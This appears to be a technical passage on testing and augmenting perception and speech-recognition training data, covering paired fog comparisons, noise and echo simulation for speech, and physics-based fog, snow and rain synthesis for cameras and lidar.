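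A paired comparison separates these causes by testing the same scene with and without the condition, as Lenhard and colleagues did for drones. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, each in a clear and a foggy version of the same image. The detector finds 120 only in the clear version and 20 only in the foggy one, and misses 150 in both. Fog therefore adds a net 100 misses, which lowers recall by 10 percentage points. Someone who tested only the foggy images would count 270 misses and might blame fog for all of them.

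Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, applied this idea on a large scale at NIST. In every scenario, a car in the CARLA driving simulator approached the same stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The team combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with a fully visible sign and three degrees of obstruction. This made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, and the team then added 1,056 with harsher weather and further obstructions. They ran five detectors trained on everyday photographs. Passing required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of about 26 metres, and to remain at least that high afterwards.

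Fog and a low sun affected the detectors most. At every degree of obstruction, raising the fog setting from 0 to 67% lowered the confidence of the team's example detector. For a sign whose colour, contrast and texture the team had altered, the average confidence at the stopping distance fell from 0.40 in clear air under a high sun to 0.02 in thick fog under a low sun.

Some runs show why the comparison needs a clear-weather version. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in heavy rain, average confidence reached 0.75 only 11 to 12 metres from the sign, far too late to stop. With the same ambulance in clear weather and the sun at the same height, it reached 0.75 at about 13.5 metres, which is also too late. The ambulance caused most of the problem, so more rainy training images would not fix it, though an engineer who saw only the rainy run might order them.

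The test was lenient in rain because the team kept the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario, although a car on a wet road would need about 51 metres to stop. Detection was also unstable or late in two drives with a real car, but a person was standing in front of the sign and the drives did not test the effect of weather. The finding on fog therefore comes only from simulation in CARLA, whose weather effects Vassilev and colleagues describe as simplified.

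The foggy scenes of Boreiko and colleagues have no fog-free version for comparison. Changing the car's size or angle removed the errors even though the fog remained, so fog alone did not cause them. Fog may still have contributed, but finding out would require testing the same cars in clear air.

Paired images must differ only in the condition being tested. A program that adds fog to a photograph may also blur edges or shift colours in ways that real fog would not. Engineers can check for this by passing the clear photograph through the same program with the fog set to zero. Even if the fog caused the failure, the comparison does not show whether training data will help, because the fog may have removed information the network needs.

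### Missing test data, artefacts and chance findings

The obvious weakness of starting from failures is the lack of test images for rare conditions. Spotlight and Domino need annotated examples of the rare cases they are meant to find, a requirement Metzen and colleagues consider unrealistic. Engineers could instead run several networks on recordings without annotations and look for disagreement, but this can miss failures that all the networks share. In the faster of the two real drives by Vassilev and colleagues, for example, all five detectors missed the stop sign until the car was within its stopping distance.

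Generated images can fill an empty test set, but their coverage depends on the prompt. When Metzen and colleagues prompted a text-to-image model with only "a car", at least one of 100 subgroups appeared less than once in 10,000 images. When they specified the colour, background and type of car, every subgroup appeared at least half as often as it would in an even split. The search for failures therefore still needs a written list of conditions, and it cannot test conditions that the text-to-image model cannot generate.

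A generated failure may also be an artefact of the generator. If the generator draws a snowplow when prompted for an orange minivan, the classifier's "snowplow" label is correct. Metzen and colleagues reply that other classifiers recognised the minivans in the same images. One classifier labelled 25% of the images as snowplows, and another only 1%. Most of the errors are therefore unlikely to have come from images of the wrong object, but one network may be more sensitive than another to subtle traces of the generator.

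Real photographs provide a stronger check. The team found 16 that matched the description, and each classifier labelled 6 to 8 of them as snowplows. The error therefore occurs outside the generated images, but the error rate on those images was a poor predictor of the rate on real photographs. One classifier failed on 1% of the generated minivans but on 6 of the 16 real ones.

A search over many subgroups will also find some that appear to fail only by chance. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 5% in each of 1,230 subgroups. With 16 images per subgroup, about nine subgroups would still show four or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Engineers can guard against this by retesting the worst subgroups on newly generated images before they make any training data. The 300 errors in 1,000 minivan images are far too many to be chance. This check is harder with real images because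 a rare subgroup may have no fresh examples. Engineers then have to set aside part of the test set before the search, which leaves even fewer images in groups that are already small.

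## Adding noise and echo to clean speech

The oldest and simplest way to make examples of a condition missing from the training data comes from speech recognition. A program computes how the condition would change a clean recording and applies that change. The words stay the same, so the original transcript is still correct and nobody has to annotate the new version.

### The recipe

The program adds echo first. In a room, a microphone picks up a voice directly and then again, later and weaker, as the sound bounces off the walls. A room impulse response describes this pattern. It is the signal the microphone would pick up after one very short click at the speaker's position. Speech can be treated as a long series of clicks of different sizes, so the program adds up the room's response to each of them. This operation is called convolution:

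y[t] = Σₖ h[k] · x[t − k]

Here x is the clean speech, h the impulse response, k a delay and y the speech as heard in the room. If h is 1 at zero delay, 0.5 at 30 milliseconds and 0 elsewhere, y is the clean speech plus a copy at half the amplitude, 30 milliseconds later. A wall would cause this echo if the reflected sound travelled about 10 metres farther than the direct sound.

Next comes the noise, at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Write P for the power of a signal, the average of its squared samples. The SNR in decibels is

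SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

Multiplying the noise by a gain g multiplies its power by g². Solving for the gain that gives the chosen SNR yields

g = √(P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)))

The program multiplies the noise by g and adds it to the speech. If speech and noise start with equal power, g is 1 for a target signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, √(1/10) ≈ 0.316 for 10 dB, and 0.1 for 20 dB.

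Pauses can distort this calculation. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech itself, so the program adds noise that is 3 dB too quiet. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues avoid this in *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) by measuring power only where the recording is not silent.

*A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller procedure. A noise such as a slamming door comes from a different place in the room than the speech, so the program applies a separate impulse response to it before adding it at a random moment. The program adds noise that comes from all directions, such as ventilation, last. For each noise, it picks an SNR of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 dB with equal probability.

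### Choosing rooms, noises and levels to fill a gap

Suppose a voice assistant must work in moving cars, but its training data contain no speech recorded in cars. The engineers have to choose impulse responses, noise recordings and a range of signal-to-noise ratios that together cover driving conditions.

A general collection of rooms may not help. Ko and colleagues simulated 600 rooms from 1 to 50 metres wide, but every ceiling was at least 2 metres high, so none of them resembles a car. The engineers would need impulse responses recorded or computed for cabins of several sizes, with the speaker in each seat. They could record noise in several cars at different speeds, with the windows open and closed and the wipers on and off. A few real conversations on the road would give the range of SNRs. They should also keep some cars out of training so that the test does not reuse the same engine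 noise.

The range of signal-to-noise ratios needs a lower limit. At −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech and may mask whole words. Those words remain in the transcript, so the recogniser learns to output words that are inaudible in the recording, much as a detector learns to report cars it can't see when its training labels include cars hidden by fog.

When engineers don't know where a device will be used, they vary the simulation settings widely. For Google's home speaker, Kim, Misra and colleagues simulated millions of room sizes with a wide range of echo times and SNRs in *Generation of Large-Scale Simulated Utterances in Virtual Rooms to Train Deep-Neural Networks* (2017). Recorded impulse responses were too scarce to cover such a range. Ko and colleagues had only 325 from three public collections, compared with 60,000 simulated ones.

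### From speaking styles to simulated rooms

Researchers trained speech recognisers on varied speech before they used computers to simulate the variety. In 1987 Richard Lippmann and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published a method they called multi-style training, meant for fighter pilots under stress. *Robust Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Weinstein, Paul and Lippmann, 1990) describes the results. Nine people spoke 35 words in styles such as fast, loud, soft and angry, and also with noise in their ears or while doing a manual task. The recogniser was a statistical model of sound sequences, not a neural network. Training it on several styles instead of normal speech alone cut its average error rate across ten conditions from 17.5% to 6.9%.

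Ko and colleagues tested whether simulated rooms could replace recorded ones. They trained neural networks on clean and altered versions of 300 hours of telephone conversations. They then tested the networks on five hours of real speech from distant microphones and a separate set of real telephone calls. The table gives word error rates in per cent. The simulated rooms in it are 10 to 30 metres wide, and "noise" means sounds from single points in the room.

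| Training speech | Distant speech | Telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated echo only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean, plus simulated echo | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean, plus recorded-room echo | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean, plus simulated echo and noise | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Clean, plus recorded-room echo and noise | 34.7 | 15.1 |

Training on the altered data removed over a third of the errors on real distant speech. Longer training does not explain this gain, because each network processed 3,600 hours of audio in total. With echo alone, recorded room responses had a 1.8-point advantage over simulated ones. Adding noise reduced it to 0.2 points, even though the simulated responses lacked the dense late echoes of real rooms.

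Training without clean recordings can make a recogniser worse on clean speech. In the telephone column, leaving them out raised the error rate by a full point, while including them made it slightly lower than the original. The loss can be larger. In *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2018), a recogniser trained on headset recordings had an error rate of 27.4% on headset speech, compared with 41.8% for one trained only on distant recordings. Karafiát, Veselý and colleagues (2017) also describe recognisers trained on noisy data as poor on clean data. Keeping the clean recordings in the mixture is an easy way to protect against this form of negative transfer.

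Simulated echo can also help when real examples of the condition are available. Ko and colleagues added headset speech with simulated echo to a training set of real meeting recordings from a distant microphone, and the error rate on distant speech fell from 45.2% to 42.6%.

### Simulated and real noisy recordings

The CHiME challenges, public contests in recognising noisy speech, allow a closer comparison between simulated and real recordings. For CHiME-3, twelve people read newspaper sentences into a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. The organisers also made simulated recordings from clean speech and background noise from the same kinds of place. To match the real recordings, the organisers copied their SNRs and tracked the speaker's position relative to the tablet. The training set has 1,600 real and 7,138 simulated sentences.

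*An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) reviews the contestants' findings. When one team discarded all the real training sentences, its word error rate on real test speech rose by only 4% relative. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the smaller training set. The result is strong evidence that a network can learn about real noise from simulated mixtures, although these mixtures were unusually close to the test conditions.

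The simulation badly overstated the benefit of one type of beamforming, a technique that combines signals from several microphones to suppress sound from other directions. It cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.8% on simulated speech but achieved only 18.2% on real speech. The simulator had delayed the voice correctly for each microphone but left out reflections from nearby surfaces, and the technique depended on their absence. Most other techniques brought similar gains on simulated and real speech.

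Vincent and colleagues also tested networks on noise that was missing from the training data. They trained one set of networks on three of the four environments and another network on an equal amount of data from all four. The table gives word error rates on real test recordings.

| Test environment | Missing from training | Included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 35.50% | 32.75% |
| Café | 20.92% | 19.41% |
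| Pedestrian area | 15.66% | 13.45% |
| Street | 12.94% | 12.40% |

Leaving an environment out of the training data raised the error rate by 4 to 16% in relative terms. Vincent and colleagues consider the effect small everywhere except on the bus. Their significance test is lenient, though, because it compares the worst training set for each environment with the second worst, not with the mixture of all four environments. Bus noise also differs most clearly from the other noises because it changes slowly and lies mainly below 400 Hz.

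Training on varied noise worked better than matching the noise exactly. A network trained only on bus data had an error rate of 45.6% on the bus, while one trained on the same amount of data from all four places had an error rate of 40.5%. Engineers filling the gap for cars should therefore train on other noises as well as car noise.

### How current recognisers do in noise

Recent recognisers learn from far more speech. OpenAI's Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, much of it recorded in imperfect conditions, and Nvidia's Parakeet trained on at least 64,000 hours, with noise added during training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, tested both on the 1,320 real test sentences of CHiME-4, which reuses the CHiME-3 recordings. Whisper's large version had a word error rate of 6.5% and Parakeet 6.2%.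 A third model, wav2vec 2.0, which had learned to transcribe from clean audiobooks, had a rate of 42.2%. The CHiME-3 organisers' baseline neural network had scored 33.4% on the real test speech.

Everyday noise is therefore a much smaller gap for the strongest systems than it was ten years ago. Echo and very loud noise remain difficult:

- Adding echo to clean audiobook speech raised the error rates of five Whisper models by 2.3 to 15.5 points in *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026). The larger the model, the smaller the loss.
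- At −10 dB, a Whisper model in *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) had an error rate of 42.8%, compared with 12.8% on clean speech. The best change to its training brought the rate in noise down only to 38.1%.
- On distant speech at low SNRs, *FFASR* (2026) reports error rates above 100% for models of the Whisper family. They hallucinate, which means that they insert fluent text that nobody spoke.

### What simulated noise still adds

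Simulated noise can still help a model that has trained on a very large speech collection, especially in languages that the collection covers thinly. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) describes fine-tuning Whisper for Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. It compares models fine-tuned on clean speech with models that also received added noise or SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency. The test speech contained eight classes of noise that were absent from training. At low SNRs, these treatments cut the word error rate of the largest model from 79.9% to 41.4%. For a medium-sized model in Sundanese, the rate fell from 199% to 56%.

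These gains are large, but SpecAugment, which adds no noise, also improved robustness considerably. The gains are measured against models fine-tuned on clean speech, and that fine-tuning may have weakened Whisper's existing tolerance to noise. The test noise was also simulated.

Adding noise may also improve recognition of ordinary speech, for reasons other than preparing the model for noisy conditions. In *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026), a small Whisper model fine-tuned on 113 hours of Pashto had an error rate of 34.4%. Changing the speed of the recordings and adding noise lowered it to 27.1% with the same training settings. But a run with neither change reached 28.6% with a higher learning rate, a larger batch and a different number format, so most of the apparent gain may have come from settings that suited one run better than the other.

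### Cleaning the audio first

Engineers can also leave the recogniser unchanged and remove noise from its input, but with current recognisers this often increases errors. Chondhekar and colleagues, at the Indian health company EkaCare, added three types of noise, each at three levels, to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. They ran the originals and the noisy versions through a widely used denoising network, then through four recognisers. Denoising increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on recordings without added noise, it raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

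Li and colleagues found the same on real noise, except with the weak recogniser. The table gives word error rates on the real CHiME-4 recordings.

| Recogniser | Noisy audio | Cleaned audio | Blend of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
| Parakeet | 6.22% | 14.72% | 5.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

A denoising network removes parts of the speech along with the noise and adds distortions of its own. If a recogniser was trained on noisy recordings, these distortions may cause more errors than the noise would, but a recogniser trained on clean speech can still benefit from denoising. Blending the noisy and cleaned signals reduces the harm, with more weight given to whichever signal the recogniser transcribes with greater confidence.

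The denoiser can also have a coverage gap. The one in the table was trained on a different collection of simulated noisy speech. Denoising lowered Whisper's error rate from 3.1% to 2.3% on test recordings from that collection, and raised it only on the CHiME recordings.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a denoiser more closely to its task in *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*. They trained it on CHiME sentences mixed with noise at −5 to 20 dB and chose the version that performed best on real CHiME recordings. Combined with a learned blend of the denoised and original sound, it lowered the error rate on real test speech from 6.7% to 6.2% for an unchanged large Whisper model, and from 35.0% to 26.1% for the smallest Whisper. Without the blend, the large model improved by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training a small front-end network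 on simulated noise can therefore help a strong recogniser, but the gain is modest and depends on keeping some of the original sound.

### People speak differently in noise

Mixing noise into a recording made in quiet doesn't change the voice, but people in noisy places speak louder, with a different balance of high and low frequencies and sometimes different timing. This is the Lombard effect. Suzuki, Abe and Nakajima name it in *Isolated word recognition in a noisy environment* as one reason why recognisers trained in quiet fail in noise.

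Weinstein and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the effect of noise on a speaker's voice from the effect of noise in the recording. One person wearing a pilot's mask and helmet spoke a 25-word vocabulary in simulated F-16 fighter noise of up to 115 dB. The mask's microphone blocked enough noise to keep the SNR at or above 23 dB, yet a recogniser trained in quiet did far worse. Training on speech recorded at several noise levels restored good performance. They conclude that the altered voice mattered more than the added noise, although an experiment with one speaker and a noise-cancelling microphone is a narrow basis for a general rule.

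The CHiME recordings support the same conclusion with more speakers. The baseline network had an error rate of 33.4% on real test speech but 21.5% on simulated versions of the same sentences. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the test speakers, who spoke less intelligibly in noisy places than in the recording booth. Speakers in a separate development set were about equally clear in both settings, and the network's error rates on their speech were close, at 16.1% for real recordings and 14.3% for simulated ones.

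Current recognisers also make more errors on real speech than on simulated speech, but the difference is smaller. In tests by Li and colleagues, Whisper had an error rate of 5.4% on simulated CHiME speech and 6.5% on real speech, while wav2vec 2.0 had 25.8% and 42.2%. The simulation leaves out reflections, which may explain part of the difference. Testing only on simulated noise would still have made all of these recognisers look better than they were.

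Engineers can capture the changed voice without recording in a noisy place by playing noise to the speakers through headphones, which changes their voices but keeps the recording clean. The stress recordings used at Lincoln Laboratory were made this way. A program can then add echo and noise as before. Recordings of other speaking styles may partly substitute for these, since Weinstein and colleagues report that multi-style training improved recognition of Lombard speech even when the training set contained none.

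## Computing fog, rain and snow from physics

Engineers can add fog, rain or snow to a clear photograph by computing how the droplets or flakes between the camera and each object would affect the light. The program needs the distance to everything in the picture, because fog hardly alters a car five metres away but can hide one at 300 metres.

Researchers who use physical models value them mainly for control. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, chose physical equations over learned image models because users can set the visibility directly and apply the method to almost any dataset with moderate resources. A visibility of 150 metres means the same thing in the program as in a written operational design domain (ODD), so engineers who find that their training data lacks images at that visibility can generate them.

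Researchers can also increase the severity of simulated weather in steps. *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images* (von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann) applies 69 combinations of snowfall and fog to 468 street photographs. A detector's average precision fell from 70.5% to 3.7% as both increased. The program changes only pixel colours, so the original bounding boxes still fit the cars.

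### Fog on a photograph

Most programs for camera fog use an equation known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

J is the brightness of a pixel in the clear photograph, and I is its brightness in fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t shrinks exponentially with the distance d, at a rate set by β. A is the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. For a colour image, the same calculation is done separately for red, green and blue.

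Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05, which is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. They call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

For example, a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 might stand on a road with a brightness of 0.5, in fog with a brightness of 0.75. The visibility is 150 metres, so β is 0.02 per metre.

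| Distance | Transmission t | Car | Road | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.548 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.015 |
| 300 m | 0.0025 | 0.7486 | 0.7494 | 0.0007 |

At 50 metres the car is already brighter than the road was in clear air, but it still stands out. A detector that relies on dark shapes might miss it, and training on foggy images could correct that. An 8-bit camera records 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart. At 300 metres the car and the road differ by a fifth of one level, so the camera will usually record the same number for both. This is information loss, and no training can recover the car. For this car, the difference drops below one level at about 217 metres, or 1.45 times the visibility.

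Computed fog can make distant objects a little too easy to find. A real camera adds electronic noise after the light has passed through the fog. The program instead multiplies a finished photograph, including its noise, by t, so distant parts of the computed image have too little noise. A car at 150 metres, where the contrast is about four brightness levels, may therefore be visible in the computed image but hidden by noise in a real one.

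This form of the equation also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere. Mohamed and Huang describe several programs that vary β, either across the scene with a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise or with height above the ground. Another program computes how light scatters in different directions, which is more accurate but needs far more memory and time.

### Finding the distances and the colour of the fog

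An ordinary photograph doesn't record the distances needed to compute fog. Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used dataset from 2018, added fog to the clear street scenes of Cityscapes, which were photographed by two cameras side by side. A program can compute an object's distance from how far it shifts between the two photographs, but where the program can't match them, some pixels get no distance or a wrong one. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes the Foggy Cityscapes method as working from incomplete depth information. Von Bernuth and colleagues, who worked with the same kind of data, found that even tiny errors in the distances produced conspicuous bright or dark spots in the fog.

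Mohamed and Huang built a pipeline called Clear2Fog that uses a neural network, Depth Pro, to estimate distance from a single photograph. They compared Depth Pro with Marigold-DC, which fills in the gaps between lidar measurements. On street scenes with distances up to 120 metres, Depth Pro was off by 15% on average and Marigold-DC by 5%. They still chose Depth Pro, because Marigold-DC placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 metres away.

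The fog equation shows why they accepted the larger error. With a visibility of 150 metres, a 15% error in the distance of a car 50 metres away changes the car's contrast from 0.11 to between 0.095 and 0.13, so the fog there looks slightly thinner or thicker. A sky placed at 40 to 50 metres would keep 37 to 45% of its original colour, and the picture would show clear sky behind a foggy street. Depth Pro put the sky at anything from 2,224 to 10,000 metres, but the exact value doesn't matter because t is practically zero throughout that range. Depth Pro was also about 23 times faster, at 1.1 seconds per image. It still misjudges distances at transparent surfaces and fine structures, which puts fog in the wrong place.

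The colour of the fog is easy to get wrong. A common method estimates it from pixels that are bright in all three colour channels, but in a clear photograph these may belong to a pale building in the foreground. Clear2Fog therefore uses only pixels more than 1,000 metres away, which are nearly always sky. A clear sky is blue, though, because air molecules scatter blue light most strongly. Fog droplets are much larger and scatter all visible colours about equally, so fog looks grey or white. Mohamed and Huang point to unnatural colour casts in Foggy Cityscapes and other earlier datasets.

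To remove the colour cast, they measured the fog colour in over 2,000 real daytime images from *ACDC* and the bad-weather drives of Bijelic and colleagues. In each dataset, the average red, green and blue values were almost equal. Average brightness was about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.86 in the other, and Clear2Fog uses these values as limits. It computes the brightness of the sampled sky, moves it to the nearest limit if it falls outside the range, and sets all three channels to that value. For example, a blue sky with red, green and blue values of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95 has a brightness of 0.63, which becomes a neutral grey of 0.64. Since the limits are averages, many real fogs must be darker or brighter than any Clear2Fog can produce.

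Von Bernuth and colleagues instead compute a separate β for red, green and blue from the size and number of the droplets. When droplets are many times larger than the wavelength of light, the three values are nearly equal, so the two approaches should produce similar images in ordinary fog.

With this pipeline, Mohamed and Huang made two foggy versions of 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of American street scenes. One version has a visibility of 150 metres throughout. In the other, each scene has a visibility of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 metres. Detectors trained on these images had mixed results in real fog.

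### Fog on lidar

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on its way to an object and back, and the droplets also reflect some of the light. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) describes how to add both effects to a recording made in clear air.

The first is simple. If P is the strength of the object's return in clear air and R its distance, the return in fog is

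P · exp(−2αR)

where α plays the same part as β for the camera and the 2 accounts for the return journey. At a visibility of 150 metres, an object 30 metres away keeps 30% of its return and an object 100 metres away keeps less than 2%.

The droplets' return is the sum of small reflections from all the fog between the sensor and the object. Nearby droplets contribute most, because the strength of a reflection falls with the square of the distance. But droplets right in front of the sensor contribute nothing, because the laser and the receiver sit side by side and the beam hasn't yet entered the receiver's field of view. The beam and the field of view overlap fully within two metres. The droplets' return therefore peaks close to the car, and the program finds the peak by numerical integration.

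A lidar set to report the strongest return gives the distance of whichever peak is higher. The program applies the same rule to each recorded point. If the object's weakened return is stronger, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. If the droplets' return is stronger, the program moves the point to the distance of that peak, so the point no longer marks the object. In thick fog this can happen to an object only 30 metres away. The program also shifts each of these false points by a small random distance, since otherwise they would all lie on a circle around the sensor.

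This rule explains a pattern in real recordings. In one foggy scene recorded by Bijelic and colleagues, a hill rose on the left of the road and open land lay on the right. Nearly all the false points appeared on the right, where no nearby object returned a stronger signal than the fog. Hahner and colleagues reproduced this half-circle of false points by simulating fog in a similar clear scene. An earlier simulation by Bijelic and colleagues, designed to match measurements in a 30-metre fog chamber, did not reproduce it. The newer program still processes recorded points one at a time, so it adds no false point for a laser pulse that returned nothing in clear air.

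Clear2Fog uses the same method and derives both the camera fog and the lidar fog from one visibility setting, so the fog is equally thick in both sensors' data. However, two fogs with the same visibility can reflect different amounts of laser light back to the lidar, because their droplets can differ in size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) computed the reflection from droplet sizes instead. In strong fog, this produced more false points than the visibility-based calculation and lowered a detector's accuracy for cars by about 10%. In moderate fog, the two calculations gave similar results.

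### Falling snow

Simulating snow also requires the distances, so that a flake behind a car does not appear in front of it. Von Bernuth and colleagues turn each pixel into a tiny coloured rectangle and place it at its distance from the camera, which rebuilds the visible part of the scene in three dimensions. They then scatter virtual flakes through the space in front of the camera. For flakes too far away to tell apart, the program fades the scene with distance instead of drawing each one.

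The snowfall rate, in millimetres per hour, determines most other properties of the snow. In ordinary snow, each cubic metre of air holds 0.47 grams of snow for every millimetre per hour, so a rate of 2 mm/h gives 0.94 grams. Dividing this by the average mass of a flake gives the number of flakes per cubic metre. Their diameters follow a measured distribution whose average grows with the rate to the power of 0.45, so quadrupling the rate makes the average flake nearly twice as wide. The flakes are flat crystals in light snow and thick clumps in heavy snow.

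Snowflakes move while a camera collects light. At 50 km/h, a car travels 23 centimetres during an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, so a nearby flake appears as a streak. The program renders an image at each of about 30 moments in the exposure, moving the flakes according to wind, gravity and the car's speed, and then averages the images.

Von Bernuth and colleagues compared their synthetic flakes by eye with their own photographs of snowy weather and found a striking resemblance. Their method adds only falling snow and fog, so roads and roofs stay bare, and a detector trained on these images would get no examples of snow-covered lane markings.

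### Rain, and why streaks are not enough

In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues simulate drops on a windscreen as well as the bright streaks that many rain programs draw over a photograph. They set the rain's intensity in millimetres per hour, its angle and the brightness of the scene. The program distributes streaks in the space between the camera and the background, then places 1,000 to 2,000 drops on a virtual windscreen 10 centimetres in front of the camera and traces how light bends through them. Only some of the drops are in the camera's view. Their average radius grows from 0.3 to 0.8 millimetres as the rain gets heavier, but their number doesn't depend on the rain's intensity because the wipers also affect it.

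The team compared the simulated falling rain with real rain. They photographed a scene in rain averaging 52 mm per hour and again just after the rain stopped, then added simulated rain to the rain-free pictures. They counted how many of 20 distinctive corners a standard image-processing program could match with a separate rain-free picture. The table gives averages over seven frames.

| Picture | Corners matched |
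|---|---|
| Dry | 16.27 |
| Real rain, 52 mm/h | 15.71 |
| Simulated rain, 40 mm/h | 15.57 |
| Simulated rain, 70 mm/h | 13.86 |
| Simulated rain, 100 mm/h | 13.14 |

Volk and colleagues conclude that the simulated rain has similar effects to real rain, but their figures suggest that it is too harsh for its nominal rate. Real rain at 52 mm per hour reduced the corner count by about 0.6, while simulated rain reduced it by 0.7 at 40 mm and 2.4 at 70 mm. The comparison relies on only seven frames, and the real rain may have been lighter than its 15-minute average when the team took them. Still, the test compared the same scene moments apart, so it is more informative than a judgement by eye.

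Rain changes the ground as well as the air. A wet road mirrors cars and sky, and its brightness and texture no longer match those of a dry one. Streaks alone can't reproduce that. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, therefore built a program called CascadeRS that adds rain in four stages, using one neural network to estimate distance and another to find the road and pavement:

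1. It flips the upper part of the picture downwards, blurs it and blends it into the ground as a reflection, with extra weight near bright areas such as the sky or headlights.
2. It draws puddles with irregular outlines from Perlin noise, restricts them to the ground, and distorts the reflections in them with waves and ripples.
3. It adds haze with the fog equation, and a thin layer of mist near the road.
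4. It draws ten layers of streaks, long and bright in the nearest layer and short and faint in the farthest, and hides each layer behind objects that are closer.

The team then measured how each effect changed the scores of two networks that label every pixel. Adding reflections to an image with streaks and haze lowered the scores more than adding puddles afterwards did. People who ranked the images for realism also found that reflections improved them most. The results of training on the full set of effects support the same point. On real rainy images, the two networks improved most on road and pavement, where intersection over union rose by 0.10 to 0.23. One of the networks got worse on rare classes such as buses and bicycles.

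Simulated streaks can also reduce accuracy more than real rain does. A separate detector had an average precision of 32.2 on clear Cityscapes images and 19.1 on real rainy images from *ACDC*. It scored 11.7 on Cityscapes images with streaks from an earlier physical program, set to 100 mm per hour. The comparison is rough because the real images show different streets, but Tijink and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that label pixels, and they blame the extreme, unrealistic streaks. An engineer who tested only on such images could overestimate how much accuracy the network loses in rain and still not learn how it performs on a wet road.

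CascadeRS lacks some of the precision that makes physical models attractive. Its rain setting runs from 0 to 100 and has no unit, so engineers can increase or decrease the rain but can't match a requirement written in millimetres per hour. The constants in its haze formula were chosen for how the haze looks. It draws reflections using one mirror line at the far edge of the ground, which is right for distant buildings but not for a nearby car, whose reflection should begin at its wheels.

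### Rendering the whole scene

Game engines and driving simulators compute the entire picture from three-dimensional models of streets, objects and lights. They can therefore move a pedestrian, turn summer into winter or lower the sun, which a program that alters photographs can't do because it is limited to what the camera recorded. They also generate the labels, as the simple scene generator of Dreossi and colleagues does, but their labels are exact to the pixel.

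Lenhard and colleagues built their paired drone images in this way, using Unreal Engine 5 and a weather add-on. They took 15 recorded flights from an earlier synthetic dataset and re-rendered about 200 frames from each for every combination of season, weather and severity. This produced 55,187 images with rain, fog, snow and falling leaves. They then trained detectors on these images to test whether they help with real drones.

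Rendering is automatic, but preparing the scenes takes manual work. To change the season, Lenhard and colleagues had to recolour or replace the vegetation in each environment. The engine's standard raindrops looked wrong in some lighting, so the team resized them and adjusted their glow and shine for each flight. For bad weather, they also dimmed the sun, cooled the colours and thickened the clouds. Scenes with rain alone still looked too clear, so they added light fog to some of them. They did this for three urban environments, so the dataset varies far more in weather than in location. Some researchers avoid such tuning by randomising colours and lighting instead of aiming for realism.

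A game engine also doesn't guarantee correct physics. The weather settings in the drone images run from 0 to 1 and, like those of CascadeRS, have no unit. Von Bernuth and colleagues say that neither the CARLA simulator nor a commercial alternative offers physically correct snow or fog. But simulators do supply exact distances, so engineers can render a clear scene and then apply the fog equation without the errors that come from estimating depth. Hahner and colleagues had earlier made foggy images from Synscapes, a dataset of rendered street scenes, using the distances that came with it.

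### Effects that the methods leave out

Each method covers only part of what bad weather does to an image. For each method, the table lists how the user sets the severity and some of the missing effects.

| Method | Severity setting | Missing effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and Huang, camera fog | Visibility in metres | Softer shadows, patchy fog, glow around lamps |
| Hahner and colleagues, lidar fog | Attenuation per metre | Patchy fog |
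| von Bernuth and colleagues, snow and fog | Snowfall in mm/h, visibility in metres | Snow on the ground |
| Volk and colleagues, rain | Rain in mm/h | Wet roads, reflections |
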